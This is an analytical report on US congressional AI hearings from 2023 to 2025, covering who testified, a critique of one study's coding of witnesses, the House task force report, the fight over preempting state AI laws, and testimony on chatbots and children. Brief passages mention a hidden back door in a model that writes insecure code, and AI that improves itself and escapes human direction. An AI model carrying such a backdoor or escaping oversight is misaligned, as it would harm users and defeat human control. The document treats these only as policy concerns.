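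Harris went further than Toner. He told the senators that self-regulation was a myth, based partly on what he had seen at Meta, and that their own proposals already contained many of the solutions. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework included licences and an independent oversight body, both of which Toner left out. Harris also argued that there was still time to act. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, describes this as a theme of the whole panel. A year earlier, NVIDIA's Dally had told the same subcommittee that the genie was already out of the bottle.

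Of the witnesses' requests, protection for whistleblowers drew most directly on their own experience, and Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) treated it as the main subject of the hearing. Federal law mostly protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law. Since few laws covered the development of AI, an engineer who thought a model was dangerous or poorly secured might have nothing illegal to report. Saunders had signed an open letter that June that made this argument. It asked companies to stop requiring staff to keep quiet about risks, to give them an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those routes had failed. OpenAI had made departing employees promise in writing not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, and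 dropped the practice only after reporters exposed it in May.

Such protection would help Congress as well as the employees. Hartzog had asked for it among many other things. Without it, university scientists who testify have to rely on published research and what companies choose to release. Toner and Saunders could describe what companies had not published because they had left and were willing to talk.

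### December: the task force's report

The task force's report has 253 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), a collection of fifteen responses. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives the length as 273 pages. The task force's report endorses no particular bill, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024).

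As that title suggests, the members wanted the agencies that already oversee medicine, finance and other industries to deal with AI in their own fields, with better tools and more expertise. The task force sided with Narayanan and IBM against Marcus, Bengio and Russell, who had wanted a new agency, and it did not propose licences. It preferred to legislate step by step. When the report came out, Lieu explained that AI was changing so fast that "we don't know what we don't know."

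**Catastrophic risk.** None of the report's 15 chapters is about loss of control. The report comes closest to the professors' warnings of catastrophe in its discussion of open models. The task force found only limited evidence for restricting them, and recommended that the government evaluate whether AI helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and keep monitoring the risks. Bengio and Russell had asked for restrictions before such evidence existed. The task force gave more weight to open models' benefits for innovation and competition, as Venkatasubramanian and Acemoglu had.

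The task force recommended standards for liability in its chapter on healthcare, where doctors and hospitals need to know who pays if software contributes to a wrong diagnosis. It did not propose the general liability for developers that Tegmark had requested.

**Research funding.** The report says federal support for basic research made today's AI possible. It recommends shared infrastructure and data for researchers, and more help in moving university discoveries to market. The Computing Research Association, in *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), wrote that the task force was "saying the right things" about research. The association's members, which include university computing departments, stood to gain from such support.

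The task force members described federal preemption of state laws as a tool Congress could use, but warned that it raises complex legal and policy questions. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The members recommended studying the rules that already apply in each sector, which left open the choice between Howard's position and Thierer's.

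As with the Senate's roadmap, it is difficult to trace any of this to a particular professor. The September hearing is a much clearer record of academic advice. In her testimony, Toner made six requests and gave her reasons, so anyone can compare a later bill with what she asked for.

The private consultations, however, influenced legislation more directly. In the next Congress, Lieu and Obernolte introduced a bill, which CALÓ News identifies as the American Leadership in AI Act, to act on many of the task force's recommendations. It covers AI standards and evaluation, research infrastructure, the government's use of AI, and crimes committed with AI. Toner had also asked for better evaluation, but the sponsors credited the task force.

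## Who testified in 2023 and 2024, and how they described AI

The September 2024 hearing with former insiders was the last of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in that Congress. Several of the best-known professors testified at them, but most witnesses on AI spoke to other committees. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counted 18 witnesses on AI across both chambers in 2022 and 131 in 2023 (*Policy and Governance*, 2026). According to an online summary from Stanford HAI, the number fell in 2024 and rose again to 102 in 2025.

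Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 107 hearings since January 2017, with 425 appearances by witnesses. A person who testified twice counts twice. The researchers searched hearing titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm" and kept the hearings that were mainly about AI. The report gives 30 January 2025 as the end date, but its figures cover the rest of that year too, so the date is probably a misprint.

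| Years | Academia (%) | Industry (%) | Government (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 26 | 13 | 35 | 26 |
| 2019–20 | 35 | 19 | 17 | 30 |
| 2021–22 | 19 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| 2023–24 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 33 |
| 2025 | 15 | 37 | 10 | 38 |

Academics and industry witnesses testified in almost equal numbers in 2023 and 2024. The academic share had earlier risen to 35 percent and then fallen to 19, but those percentages mean little because Congress heard so few AI witnesses, only five in 2017, that a single panel could change them a lot. The fall after 2024 is more significant. Academics went from a quarter of witnesses in 2023–24, or at least 32 appearances, to 15 percent in 2025, or about 15 appearances. The share of research witnesses usually falls by about two percentage points when one party controls both the House and the presidency, but the academic share fell by ten.

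Stanford HAI's "other" category includes civil society and nonprofit organisations. Trade associations are also nonprofits, so some business lobbyists may be counted there. How they are classified can greatly change industry's share of a single panel. On 12 September 2023, the day Hartzog testified, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a separate hearing on transparency in AI. Hendrix lists four witnesses: Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon; Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS; and executives of two technology trade associations. Industry supplied half of that panel if the trade associations count as industry, and none of it if they count as "other".

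University staff who testified without the title of professor are just as hard to classify. For example, the House Science Committee's June 2023 panel included Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard, and Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Twenty-one witnesses or sixteen

In a March 2026 paper, Rachel Leach studied Blumenthal's six hearings as a set. She writes in the abstract that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and later that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. But her methods section and appendix both give 21 witnesses, who spoke over 15 hours of recorded hearings. The appendix labels each witness.

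| Hearing | Academic label | Technology industry label only | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Marcus (also industry) | Altman, Montgomery | |
| Principles for regulation | Russell; Bengio (also industry) | Amodei | |
| Legislating on AI | Hartzog | Dally, Smith | |
| Future of journalism | Jarvis | | Coffey, LeGeyt, Lynch (media companies and associations) |
| Election deepfakes | | Ahmed, Colman, Gupta | Scanlan (state government) |
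| Insiders' perspectives | Harris (formerly civil society); Toner (formerly industry) | | Mitchell (AI ethics research and industry), Saunders (formerly industry) |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Eight of the 21 witnesses (38 percent) are labeled only as technology industry. Counting Marcus and Bengio as industry too raises the total to ten (48 percent), and adding Mitchell raises it to eleven (52 percent). The share reaches 62 percent only by also counting Toner and Saunders, who had left OpenAI.

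Leach does not explain how she arrived at sixteen. Both of her numbers would fit if she left out the journalism hearing and David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, and counted Mitchell and Saunders with industry and Marcus and Bengio with the universities. If she did, her result is inflated, because she coded none of the five people left out as having a tie to the technology industry.

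The academic share also depends on how one treats people with two labels.

| Who counts as academic | Number | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an academic label | 7 | 33% |
| The same, without Marcus and Bengio | 5 | 24% |
| The same, without Toner as well | 4 | 19% |
| Only Russell, Hartzog and Jarvis, who have no second label | 3 | 14% |

All seven held university posts when they testified, so 33 percent is the best figure for the share of academic witnesses. Counted the same way, eleven witnesses, or 52 percent, spoke for a company or trade association, including the three from the media.

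The subcommittee therefore invited a larger share of academics and a much larger share of industry witnesses than Congress as a whole did, and few others. Its panels are not representative of AI hearings in general, and neither are Schumer's Insight Forums, where companies far outnumbered universities. The House heard more witnesses than the Senate on most AI subjects. For 2017 to 2025, Stanford HAI counted 49 House witnesses on national security and defence against 25 in the Senate, and 36 on finance and economic policy against 3.

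### Professors with company ties

Leach's labels for Marcus and Bengio raise the question of how company ties affect testimony. Marcus had founded AI companies, but Leach's appendix lists Bengio under the Université de Montréal and Mila, a Quebec research institute, neither of which is a company. Leach also labels past jobs inconsistently. She labels Toner "formerly Tech Industry" because Toner sat on OpenAI's board, but labels Harris, who had worked at Meta, "formerly Civil Society".

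Several other academic witnesses had outside interests that are on the record.

| Witness | Tie | How Congress learned of it | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought | Blumenthal and Marcus both mentioned it | Approval before large-scale release |
| Howard | Founded a company that makes educational products | The chair mentioned it | Federal rules and money for AI training |
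| Calo | Advised companies, worked with a law firm and sat on a think tank's board | His written statement only | Limits on the data companies can collect |
| Chowdhury | Ran a nonprofit that assesses AI systems for clients | She told the members | Independent audits and a test agencies must pass before using AI |
| Toner | Former director of OpenAI's nonprofit parent | It was the reason for her invitation | Transparency, audits and whistleblower protection |

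These ties did not make the witnesses lenient towards industry. Marcus and Bengio each asked for one of the strictest regimes anyone proposed. Counting them as industry witnesses would make company witnesses look much keener on regulation than they were. A tie can bias testimony in other ways. For example, a person who sells audits gains when the law requires them. Toner's best evidence also came from her tie.

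The list is a minimum because both chambers' disclosure rules have gaps. Leach's study excludes lobbying and corporate funding of academic research, although she thinks both matter. Some scientists with university ties spoke for companies, as Lipton and Madry did at the Insight Forums.

### Three ideas about AI

Leach wanted to know how industry shapes what legislators take for granted. She relied on the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that a society has most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before investment and habit fix its form. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed in the 1950s. It cut labour costs on large farms, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. When an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on it, many people dismissed the critics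 as enemies of progress.

She read the hearings for similar habits of thought. She marked passages of one to six lines, mostly about three, grouped them into themes and wrote memos on the beliefs they shared. She identified three.

| Idea | Witnesses she quotes | Senators she quotes |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring tremendous benefits | Dally, Altman, Russell | Blumenthal, Durbin, Booker |
| AI is inevitable | Dally, Altman | Blumenthal, Booker |
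| AI nationalism: American companies' work on AI advances the country's values and interests | Gupta, Montgomery, Altman, Dally | Klobuchar, Coons, Blumenthal |

Altman told senators in May 2023 that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat. This is Leach's best example of a senator repeating an industry idea with more certainty. Blumenthal may have taken the two examples from Altman, who had testified in the same room, but many other people were talking about both problems.

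Leach infers that Altman believes AI is inevitable, though Altman never said so. Altman offered the senators a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that institutions could adapt, and building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once. Leach bases the inference on the fact that Altman did not include the option of not building it.

The third idea covers the most varied statements. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Chris Coons worried that AI built in China would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Those remarks fit the label well. Leach also includes Montgomery's case for regulating uses of AI and Altman's wish to protect small companies and open-source projects, which fit less well. Neither view is specific to one country,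 and the passages she quotes don't mention other countries.

### Did the senators learn these ideas from industry?

Leach argues that company witnesses set out these ideas and senators took them up, but the dates do not always support her. Her examples of inevitability include Dally's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle and Booker's that nobody could put it back. Booker spoke in May 2023, before Dally did in September. Coons also spoke in May, before Gupta testified. Leach places Dally's remark about preserving America's lead at the first hearing, the same one as Coons's, but Dally appeared only at the third.

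Senators could have picked up the ideas elsewhere. Sarah Myers West runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. According to the institute's *Congress Is Racing to Regulate AI*, she said the friendly tone of Altman's first hearing showed how well events such as his private dinner with lawmakers had worked. If she is right, that supports Leach's larger point about influence, but it also makes the hearings a poor place to observe it. The ideas could also have come from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that public attention to AI tends to come before policymakers' attention, though on ethical questions this held only when the public was discussing AI's economic side.

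Russell is the only academic Leach quotes in support of any of the three ideas. She quotes his $14 quadrillion estimate, which fits her first category because he did believe in enormous benefits from AI. But the quotation ends before his warning about control, which makes his sentence sound promotional.

Her choice of passages also limits what she can show. She quotes five of the 21 witnesses and five Democratic senators. She does not quote Hawley, the panel's senior Republican, who feared corporate control of AI, a concern that is hard to describe as an industry idea. She credits no passage to the journalism hearing or the hearing with insiders. Hartzog appears only in her appendix, though he had complained that companies call innovation unstoppable or fragile as it suits them. Leach reaches nearly the same conclusion about industry witnesses two and a half years later.

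She says she focused on beliefs that drew on older visions of technological progress or on industry's version of the public interest. That is a reasonable way to study industry's influence, but it can't show whether those beliefs were more common than others, such as the fear of fraud or of losing control of AI. She coded the hearings alone, reports no check by a second reader, and gives no number for how often each idea appeared.

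The sample would be too small for a firm comparison even with perfect coding. If her quotations were a complete list, four of the eight people with only a technology industry label would have voiced at least one of the three ideas, compared with one of the seven academics. If five of those fifteen people were picked at random, the five would include at most one academic about 18 percent of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

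Leach cites a stronger claim of this type from Ari Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021). Waldman found that technology executives described privacy as a matter of individual control at every one of more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. That claim is easier to test, because it would be disproved by one of those hearings where executives didn't describe privacy this way. Hartzog and Calo were arguing against this view when they told senators that asking for consent was not enough.

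### What larger collections of transcripts could measure

Researchers have built collections of hearing transcripts that could settle some of these questions. The largest, *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers 32,697 hearings by 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024. It lists witnesses, records who wrote the prepared statements and counts how often each member speaks. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) covers fewer hearings, 16,130, but splits them into 3.3 million separate speeches and pairs questions with answers. It lists 69,149 witnesses, with affiliations where the official records give them.

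Neither collection is ready for studying testimony on AI. Rudra and colleagues' ends in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Hiray and colleagues could find few transcripts from 2023. The government can take up to two years to publish a transcript, so most of those from 2023 and 2024 should be available by now. Hiray and colleagues have released their code, which a researcher could use to update their collection.

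With current transcripts, a researcher could measure how much time academics and company witnesses get to speak, whether the two parties ask them different kinds of questions, and who voices an idea first, which would test Leach's claim directly. Rudra and colleagues have already shown that questions carry information about the questioner's party. Their software guessed the party correctly 59 percent of the time, eight points better than always guessing the larger party, and more than 70 percent of the time in some committees. When people checked a sample by hand, however, they found that the software had handled only 291 of 379 questions correctly.

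Counting ideas takes more work than counting words. In Hiray and colleagues' study of energy policy, two people independently labelled each of 1,000 sentences as for fossil fuels, against them, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a language model on the labels and applied it to the remaining sentences. Although they had already filtered the sentences by keyword, 291 of the 1,000 were irrelevant. A similar study of AI could label statements for and against licences, for example, but it would need the same human checks.

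*A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) is closer to Leach's approach because it also works with whole statements. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select 14 hearings on genetically modified organisms and 26 on abortion. These hearings included 172 witnesses, counted separately for each subject, and 10,173 statements. Applying the same method to the 107 AI hearings counted by Stanford HAI would give a researcher enough academics and company witnesses to compare.

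*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines 2,664 public comments to federal agencies on AI rules and finds that businesses supplied less evidence than universities, government bodies and civil society groups did. The result may not apply to hearings, where witnesses have five minutes to speak and a reason to please the senators.

### Academic and industry witnesses compared

The first two rows below are based on counts. The others are judgements from reading the 2023 and 2024 testimony, and another reader might weigh the exceptions differently.

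| | Academic witnesses | Industry witnesses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI witnesses, 2023–24 | 25% | 27% | Measured, by Stanford HAI |
| Evidence supplied | More | Less | Measured, in comments to agencies only |
| Dangers named | Every kind, from false arrests and lost wages to loss of control | Mostly misuse, bias and risks from future models | Judged by reading |
| Remedies | Approval, licences, duties, bans, audits and liability, with sharp disagreement over licences | Rules for high-risk uses or the most capable models, and money for testing | Judged by reading |
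| Burden of proof | Often on the company, before release | On the company to pass tests or assess itself, with present products mostly free to stay on sale | Judged by reading |
| Inevitability | Rarely assumed; Hartzog attacked the idea | Dally stated it; others mostly assumed that development would continue | Judged by reading |
| China | A country to reach agreement with, or a threat to keep in proportion | Mainly a competitor | Judged by reading |

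The academics disagreed with one another about AI's dangers more than they disagreed with the industry witnesses. Bengio feared that people would lose control of AI, while Vallor called many claims about extinction wildly exaggerated. Industry witnesses were also divided. Amodei warned of biological weapons, and Dally dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction. Company witnesses were in a difficult position because they were describing the dangers of things they sold. In AI Now Institute's *The Senate Is Getting a Crash Course on How to Regulate AI*, West called this an irony when discussing Altman's testimony.

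**Remedies.** Company and university witnesses were each divided over whether to create a new agency. Among company witnesses, Altman and Smith wanted one and Montgomery opposed it. Among academics, Marcus, Russell and Bengio wanted one, while Narayanan thought existing regulators could do the job. Views on lawsuits differed more by employer. Hartzog and Marcus wanted people to be able to sue, while IBM asked Congress to leave enforcement to agencies. Both groups wanted the government to pay for AI research, the request on which their interests overlapped most. Leach mentions an earlier federal commission, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which in 2020 recommended public money for shared research computing to "democratize" access.

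The groups differed most on who should bear the burden of proof. Marcus, Russell, Bengio and Tegmark all wanted developers to convince outsiders that a powerful system was safe before releasing it. Altman and Amodei accepted tests before release, but Altman's licences would have applied only to future models, and Montgomery wanted companies to assess themselves. Toner, Chowdhury and Ho were exceptions on the academic side, asking for information and audits but not a general power to block a release. Altman later moved much further from most of the academics' position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to an account quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

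Among the academics, Russell came closest to sharing industry's view that AI development was inevitable, because he thought companies had an enormous financial incentive to continue and nobody could police the spread of software. He still wanted the law to keep unsafe systems off the market, even if no system qualified as safe. Marcus agreed with Booker that nobody was going to pause, but he too wanted to hold back large releases. Amodei, from industry, wrote that a substantial slowdown might be necessary if companies could not meet safety standards.

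Bengio wanted the United States to negotiate safety rules with China first, and Russell thought Americans had slightly overstated the Chinese threat. Among company witnesses, Altman worried that a badly designed agency would let China catch up, although he also supported an international body. Amodei and Dally both wanted to protect America's lead, but Amodei asked for tighter security along the chip supply chain, while Dally, whose company sells chips abroad, warned against export controls. In May 2025, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to win the AI race against China. Fortune described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

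## 2025: professors on both sides of the fight over state AI laws

In January 2025 Republicans, who already held the House, took control of the Senate and the White House, and committees began asking different questions about AI. In 2023 senators had mostly asked what companies should prove before releasing a product. Now members asked how to stay ahead of China, how chatbots were affecting children, and whether a federal law should override new state AI laws. Academics made up a smaller share of AI witnesses than before, and those who testified about state laws disagreed.

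### DeepSeek and the case for open research

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 rivalled leading American systems, and DeepSeek's app soon overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in US app stores. On 8 April a House Science subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte, who had led the House's AI task force, held a hearing on DeepSeek.

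Julia Stoyanovich, the New York University computer scientist who had complained about the balance of Schumer's first forum, was the only university witness. According to Hendrix, she told members that DeepSeek disclosed at least as much as any American vendor about its models' design, training methods and test results. But she said publishing a model's weights was not enough, because the weights do not show why the model behaves as it does or what it has failed to learn. Like Marcus in 2023, she wanted developers to disclose their training data, and she said neither DeepSeek nor the leading American companies disclosed enough.

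She used the comparison to support three requests: public money for open research, incentives for companies to be transparent, and a strong data protection law. The first request included funding for the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing program that the CREATE AI Act would make permanent. Her group had used the pilot version to test language models. Obernolte, who had reintroduced the bill, invited her to promote it.

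DeepSeek's example supports her second request better than her first, because the company grew out of a high-frequency trading firm and its success is weak evidence for public research funding. Her better evidence for the first was that her lab and others were losing doctoral recruits, some of whom preferred to stay in Europe, because American grants had become unpredictable. When Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that China took everyone's data without paying, she answered that American companies did too and would not say how they used it.

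Stoyanovich also told members that openness gives a country control, because it sets the rules for what developers disclose. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that a developer can hide a back door in a model, such as an instruction to write insecure code on an American network, and that nobody could yet detect one. Even full documentation would not help if the developer lied.

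### The ten-year moratorium

At the same hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counted 958 AI bills pending across the country, most of them in state legislatures, and repeated his 2024 request for a moratorium. Obernolte also wanted Congress to override state laws, but said that "we can't preempt something with nothing", meaning that Congress would first have to write federal rules.

House Republicans nevertheless put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's main spending bill. While the House was considering it, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. The four witnesses Hendrix lists came from the AI Now Institute, R Street, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the investment firm General Catalyst, and none was a professor.

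The strongest resistance came from the states. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June, praising the spending bill but objecting to the moratorium. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had co-chaired the task force, said 20 Republican attorneys general and 130 Republican state lawmakers also opposed it. The Senate then rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to one, as Lieu reminded colleagues at a House Judiciary Committee hearing that September, published as *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

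Supporters of preemption tried again on 17 September, when Kinsey Fabrizio, head of the Consumer Technology Association, asked a House Oversight subcommittee for a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws so that Congress would have time to write its own. In November, Republicans were reportedly considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, objected that "there's no reason for Congress to stop states from regulating the harms of AI" (Amy Miller, *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws*, 2025). Congress passed no preemption law that year.

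### Kevin Frazier's argument for one national market

The fullest academic debate took place on 18 September, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing that Issa chaired and had titled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that Republicans invited three witnesses who favoured preemption: Thierer; David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank; and Kevin Frazier, a fellow but not a professor at the University of Texas School of Law. The fourth witness, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, opposed it.

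In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) based his case on the Constitution. He argued that Americans replaced their first, looser union partly because states exploited one another, as when New York charged ships a fee for passing through its waters. He concluded that the federal government alone should deal with anything that threatens the whole country's economy or security. He put frontier AI in that category, writing, for example, that AI had made biological weapons easier to build while defences had not kept up.

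Frazier then argued that a state's power ends at its border, however large its economy. A 2023 Supreme Court decision posed a difficulty for this argument because it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, although the ban affected farmers elsewhere. Frazier answered that "a pig is a pig". A farmer can build new pens for the Californian market without changing the product, he argued, but a model trained to satisfy one state's rules will differ from a model trained to satisfy another's. He said that no company can afford fifty training runs, each of which may last months, so one state's rules would shape the model that everyone uses, and people in Texas would live under rules made by legislators they could not vote out.

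Frazier wanted Washington to govern the development of frontier AI and the states to govern its use. States could still prosecute deception, set standards for what their own agencies buy, and require disclosures in schools or hospitals. He also suggested that Congress let people sue over another state's AI law if it affected them.

That last suggestion points to a weakness in his constitutional argument. If the Constitution already forbade such laws, companies could ask the courts to strike them down, and Congress would not need to act. The pork decision suggests that the courts might refuse. Frazier's practical argument about training runs is stronger because it does not depend on how judges read the Constitution.

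### Neil Richards's argument for state experiment

In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, Richards (2025) drew on research with Woodrow Hartzog, who had warned senators about half measures two years earlier. Richards thought nobody could define AI precisely enough for a general ban on state AI laws. Companies are building AI into almost every computer system, so a ban on regulating it could become a ban on regulating anything people do with a computer. He also expected AI to cause harms that nobody could yet foresee, and called it reckless to stop states from responding to them.

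Second, states had written most of America's internet law while Congress did little. Without state laws, he said, the country would have no general requirement for website privacy policies, no duty to tell people about data breaches and no limits on facial recognition. Third, he argued that regulation does not stifle innovation, because people adopt technology only when they trust it. Without state privacy and security laws, he said, "we would still be afraid to give our credit card numbers to Amazon." He offered no evidence for this, and federal law already limited what cardholders could lose to fraud.

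Frazier and Richards both cited Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory for "novel social and economic experiments". Frazier said people forget the end of the sentence, which says the experiments should be "without risk to the rest of the country". In his view, California's experiments did pose such a risk. Richards had quoted the whole sentence in his written testimony.

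Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Congress had ever overridden state laws without replacing them with a national law. Richards could not think of a case. Thierer had mentioned one partial precedent in his opening statement, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restricted state taxes on internet access. The 2025 moratorium would have been broader, covering a whole technology rather than one kind of tax.

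### How far apart they were

Lieu asked Richards how a company could comply if one state required no safety tests on a model, another required tests in 27 areas, and another in 35. Richards said it would be very challenging. He told Lieu that he opposed broad preemption, not all preemption, and would welcome a reasonable federal AI law, which would naturally override conflicting state laws. He had been less flexible in his written statement, where he answered "emphatically" that Congress should not preempt state laws at this stage.

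Lieu's example is also less damaging than it sounds. A company that ran all 35 tests could probably satisfy every state. Complying with every state would be impossible only if one required what another forbade, and Frazier gave no example of that. The remaining objections are the cost of meeting the strictest standard and the unfairness of letting one state set it.

As evidence of cost, Frazier cited research by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, which found that changing a privacy policy could cost a small company $6,000 in legal fees, against a monthly budget of about $55,000. This was weak evidence about the cost of regulating frontier models, since few start-ups train them. Privacy rules mostly concern how companies treat their customers, a kind of regulation Frazier wanted to leave to the states. Thierer's count of state bills was similarly flawed because most had not passed.

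Richards's history has the same limitation. Laws on data breaches and employees' passwords show that states can regulate how companies use technology, but not that a state can write good rules for training a frontier model, a task that may require classified information about weapons. When Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked where states should lead, Richards said particularly on "deployment of AI rather than generation of AI", which is close to Frazier's distinction.

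They disagreed mainly about what should happen while Congress has no law on AI. Frazier wrote that federal inaction does not entitle a state to regulate a national matter. On that view, until Congress acted, nobody would regulate the development of the models he thought could help people make biological weapons. Richards preferred imperfect state laws to none. His position is safer for the public because Congress had seldom passed technology laws, although it would give California a great deal of influence over everyone else's AI.

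The use rule is also hard to apply. Frazier criticised a California bill that would have made AI companions put factual accuracy before a child's preferences, and asked who would decide whether Santa Claus is real. The bill dealt with a product that children use, which seems to be a matter for the states by his own test. But a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, which would affect everyone.

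He was less critical of SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that has since become law. He called it the "least bad" state bill he had seen on AI development and praised its disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, but he wanted Congress to adopt them instead. Richards said he had not studied the bill closely enough to discuss it under oath.

Johnson also warned that preemption could block lawsuits as well as override state statutes. Judges rather than legislatures developed negligence law, but the Supreme Court has held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" can override it too. Frazier told Issa that negligence law would survive unless Congress clearly said otherwise. Several people in the room had lost children after the children used chatbots or other online services, and some were suing.

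### What researchers knew about chatbots and children

Some of the same parents had testified two days earlier, on 16 September, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*, lists the panel as three parents, a representative of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Mitch Prinstein. Prinstein spoke for the American Psychological Association as its chief of psychology, so he was not an academic witness in the sense used here, but he was the panel's source for university research.

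Prinstein (2025) reported in *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein* that more than half of young people used chatbots at least a few times a month. He also cited a study, not yet published, in which 10 to 20 percent of children under 13 used generative AI despite age limits and parental controls. He used these figures to argue that Congress should act without waiting for long-term studies and should not repeat its mistake with social media.

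The numbers measure how many children could be at risk, not how many have been harmed. To explain how the toys could cause harm, Prinstein relied on decades of research into child development. Babies and toddlers learn from the subtle responses of their caregivers, and small children do not reliably tell real things from imaginary ones. They may therefore treat a talking toy as a friend, become attached to it, and lose it when their parents stop paying for the subscription. A child might also tell the toy about abuse, and few manufacturers had planned for that. This reasoning is plausible, but Prinstein conceded that the consequences of such attachments were unknown. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) asked for a way to link records of chatbot use to health data, with users' consent, so that researchers could study those consequences.

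Professional researchers had a larger role at the House Energy and Commerce hearing on chatbots on 18 November. The witnesses were Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist whose article on "AI psychosis" Richards had cited in September; John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist; and Jennifer King, a privacy fellow at Stanford. The psychiatrists said that people were increasingly turning to chatbots first for mental health help, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers hold hearing on AI safety regulation recommendations*. Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, asked what safeguards could keep teenagers from forming unsafe relationships with chatbots. Torous began by saying that "we're still learning" about such relationships, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*.

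King presented the firmest evidence, though it was about privacy. She and her colleagues had read the privacy policies of the six American developers of frontier chatbots. All six trained their models on customers' conversations by default, except those of business customers, and at least two seemed to offer no way to opt out. Half appeared to keep conversations indefinitely. Only one said explicitly that it tried to remove personal details before training.

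In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King (2025) explained that language models sometimes memorise their training data and repeat it word for word, and that people tell chatbots things they would never post online. She wanted companies to ask before using conversations for training, and to remove any conversation about a sensitive subject such as health. Her study can show only what companies say they do, since outsiders cannot inspect their systems. That is partly why she also wanted vetted researchers to have access to training data.

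King also asked Congress to make companies measure and report harm to their users. Her model was a new California law that requires companies selling companion chatbots to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. She thought Congress should go further and include users' own reports of harm. Richards had argued two months earlier that Congress would learn what to do from states' experiments, and King's proposal was an example.

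### Who raised catastrophic risk

Members of both parties were preparing bills on chatbots, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in late September. But catastrophic AI risk was a minor subject at that year's hearings, and academics seldom raised it. King's testimony on chatbots does not mention it. The table shows who raised it at three of the House hearings, and why.

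| Hearing | Who raised it | Danger | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 8 April | Jay Obernolte, the chair | A test that found DeepSeek's model the worst at withholding information about biological weapons | American leadership in setting AI standards |
| Science, 8 April | Gregory Allen, of a Washington think tank | AI that lets incompetent people make biological weapons | Strict rules for the worst dangers and voluntary guidance for the rest |
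| Oversight, 17 September | Samuel Hammond, a think-tank economist | AI that improves itself and outperforms people in every field | Real-time government monitoring of frontier AI |
| Judiciary, 18 September | Frazier | Biological weapons | Federal control of frontier AI development |
| Judiciary, 18 September | Richards, in writing | Biological weapons and new ways to hack computers | Freedom for states to respond |
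| Judiciary, 18 September | Kevin Kiley, a California Republican | AI that improves itself and escapes human direction | A federal framework, and money for safety research |

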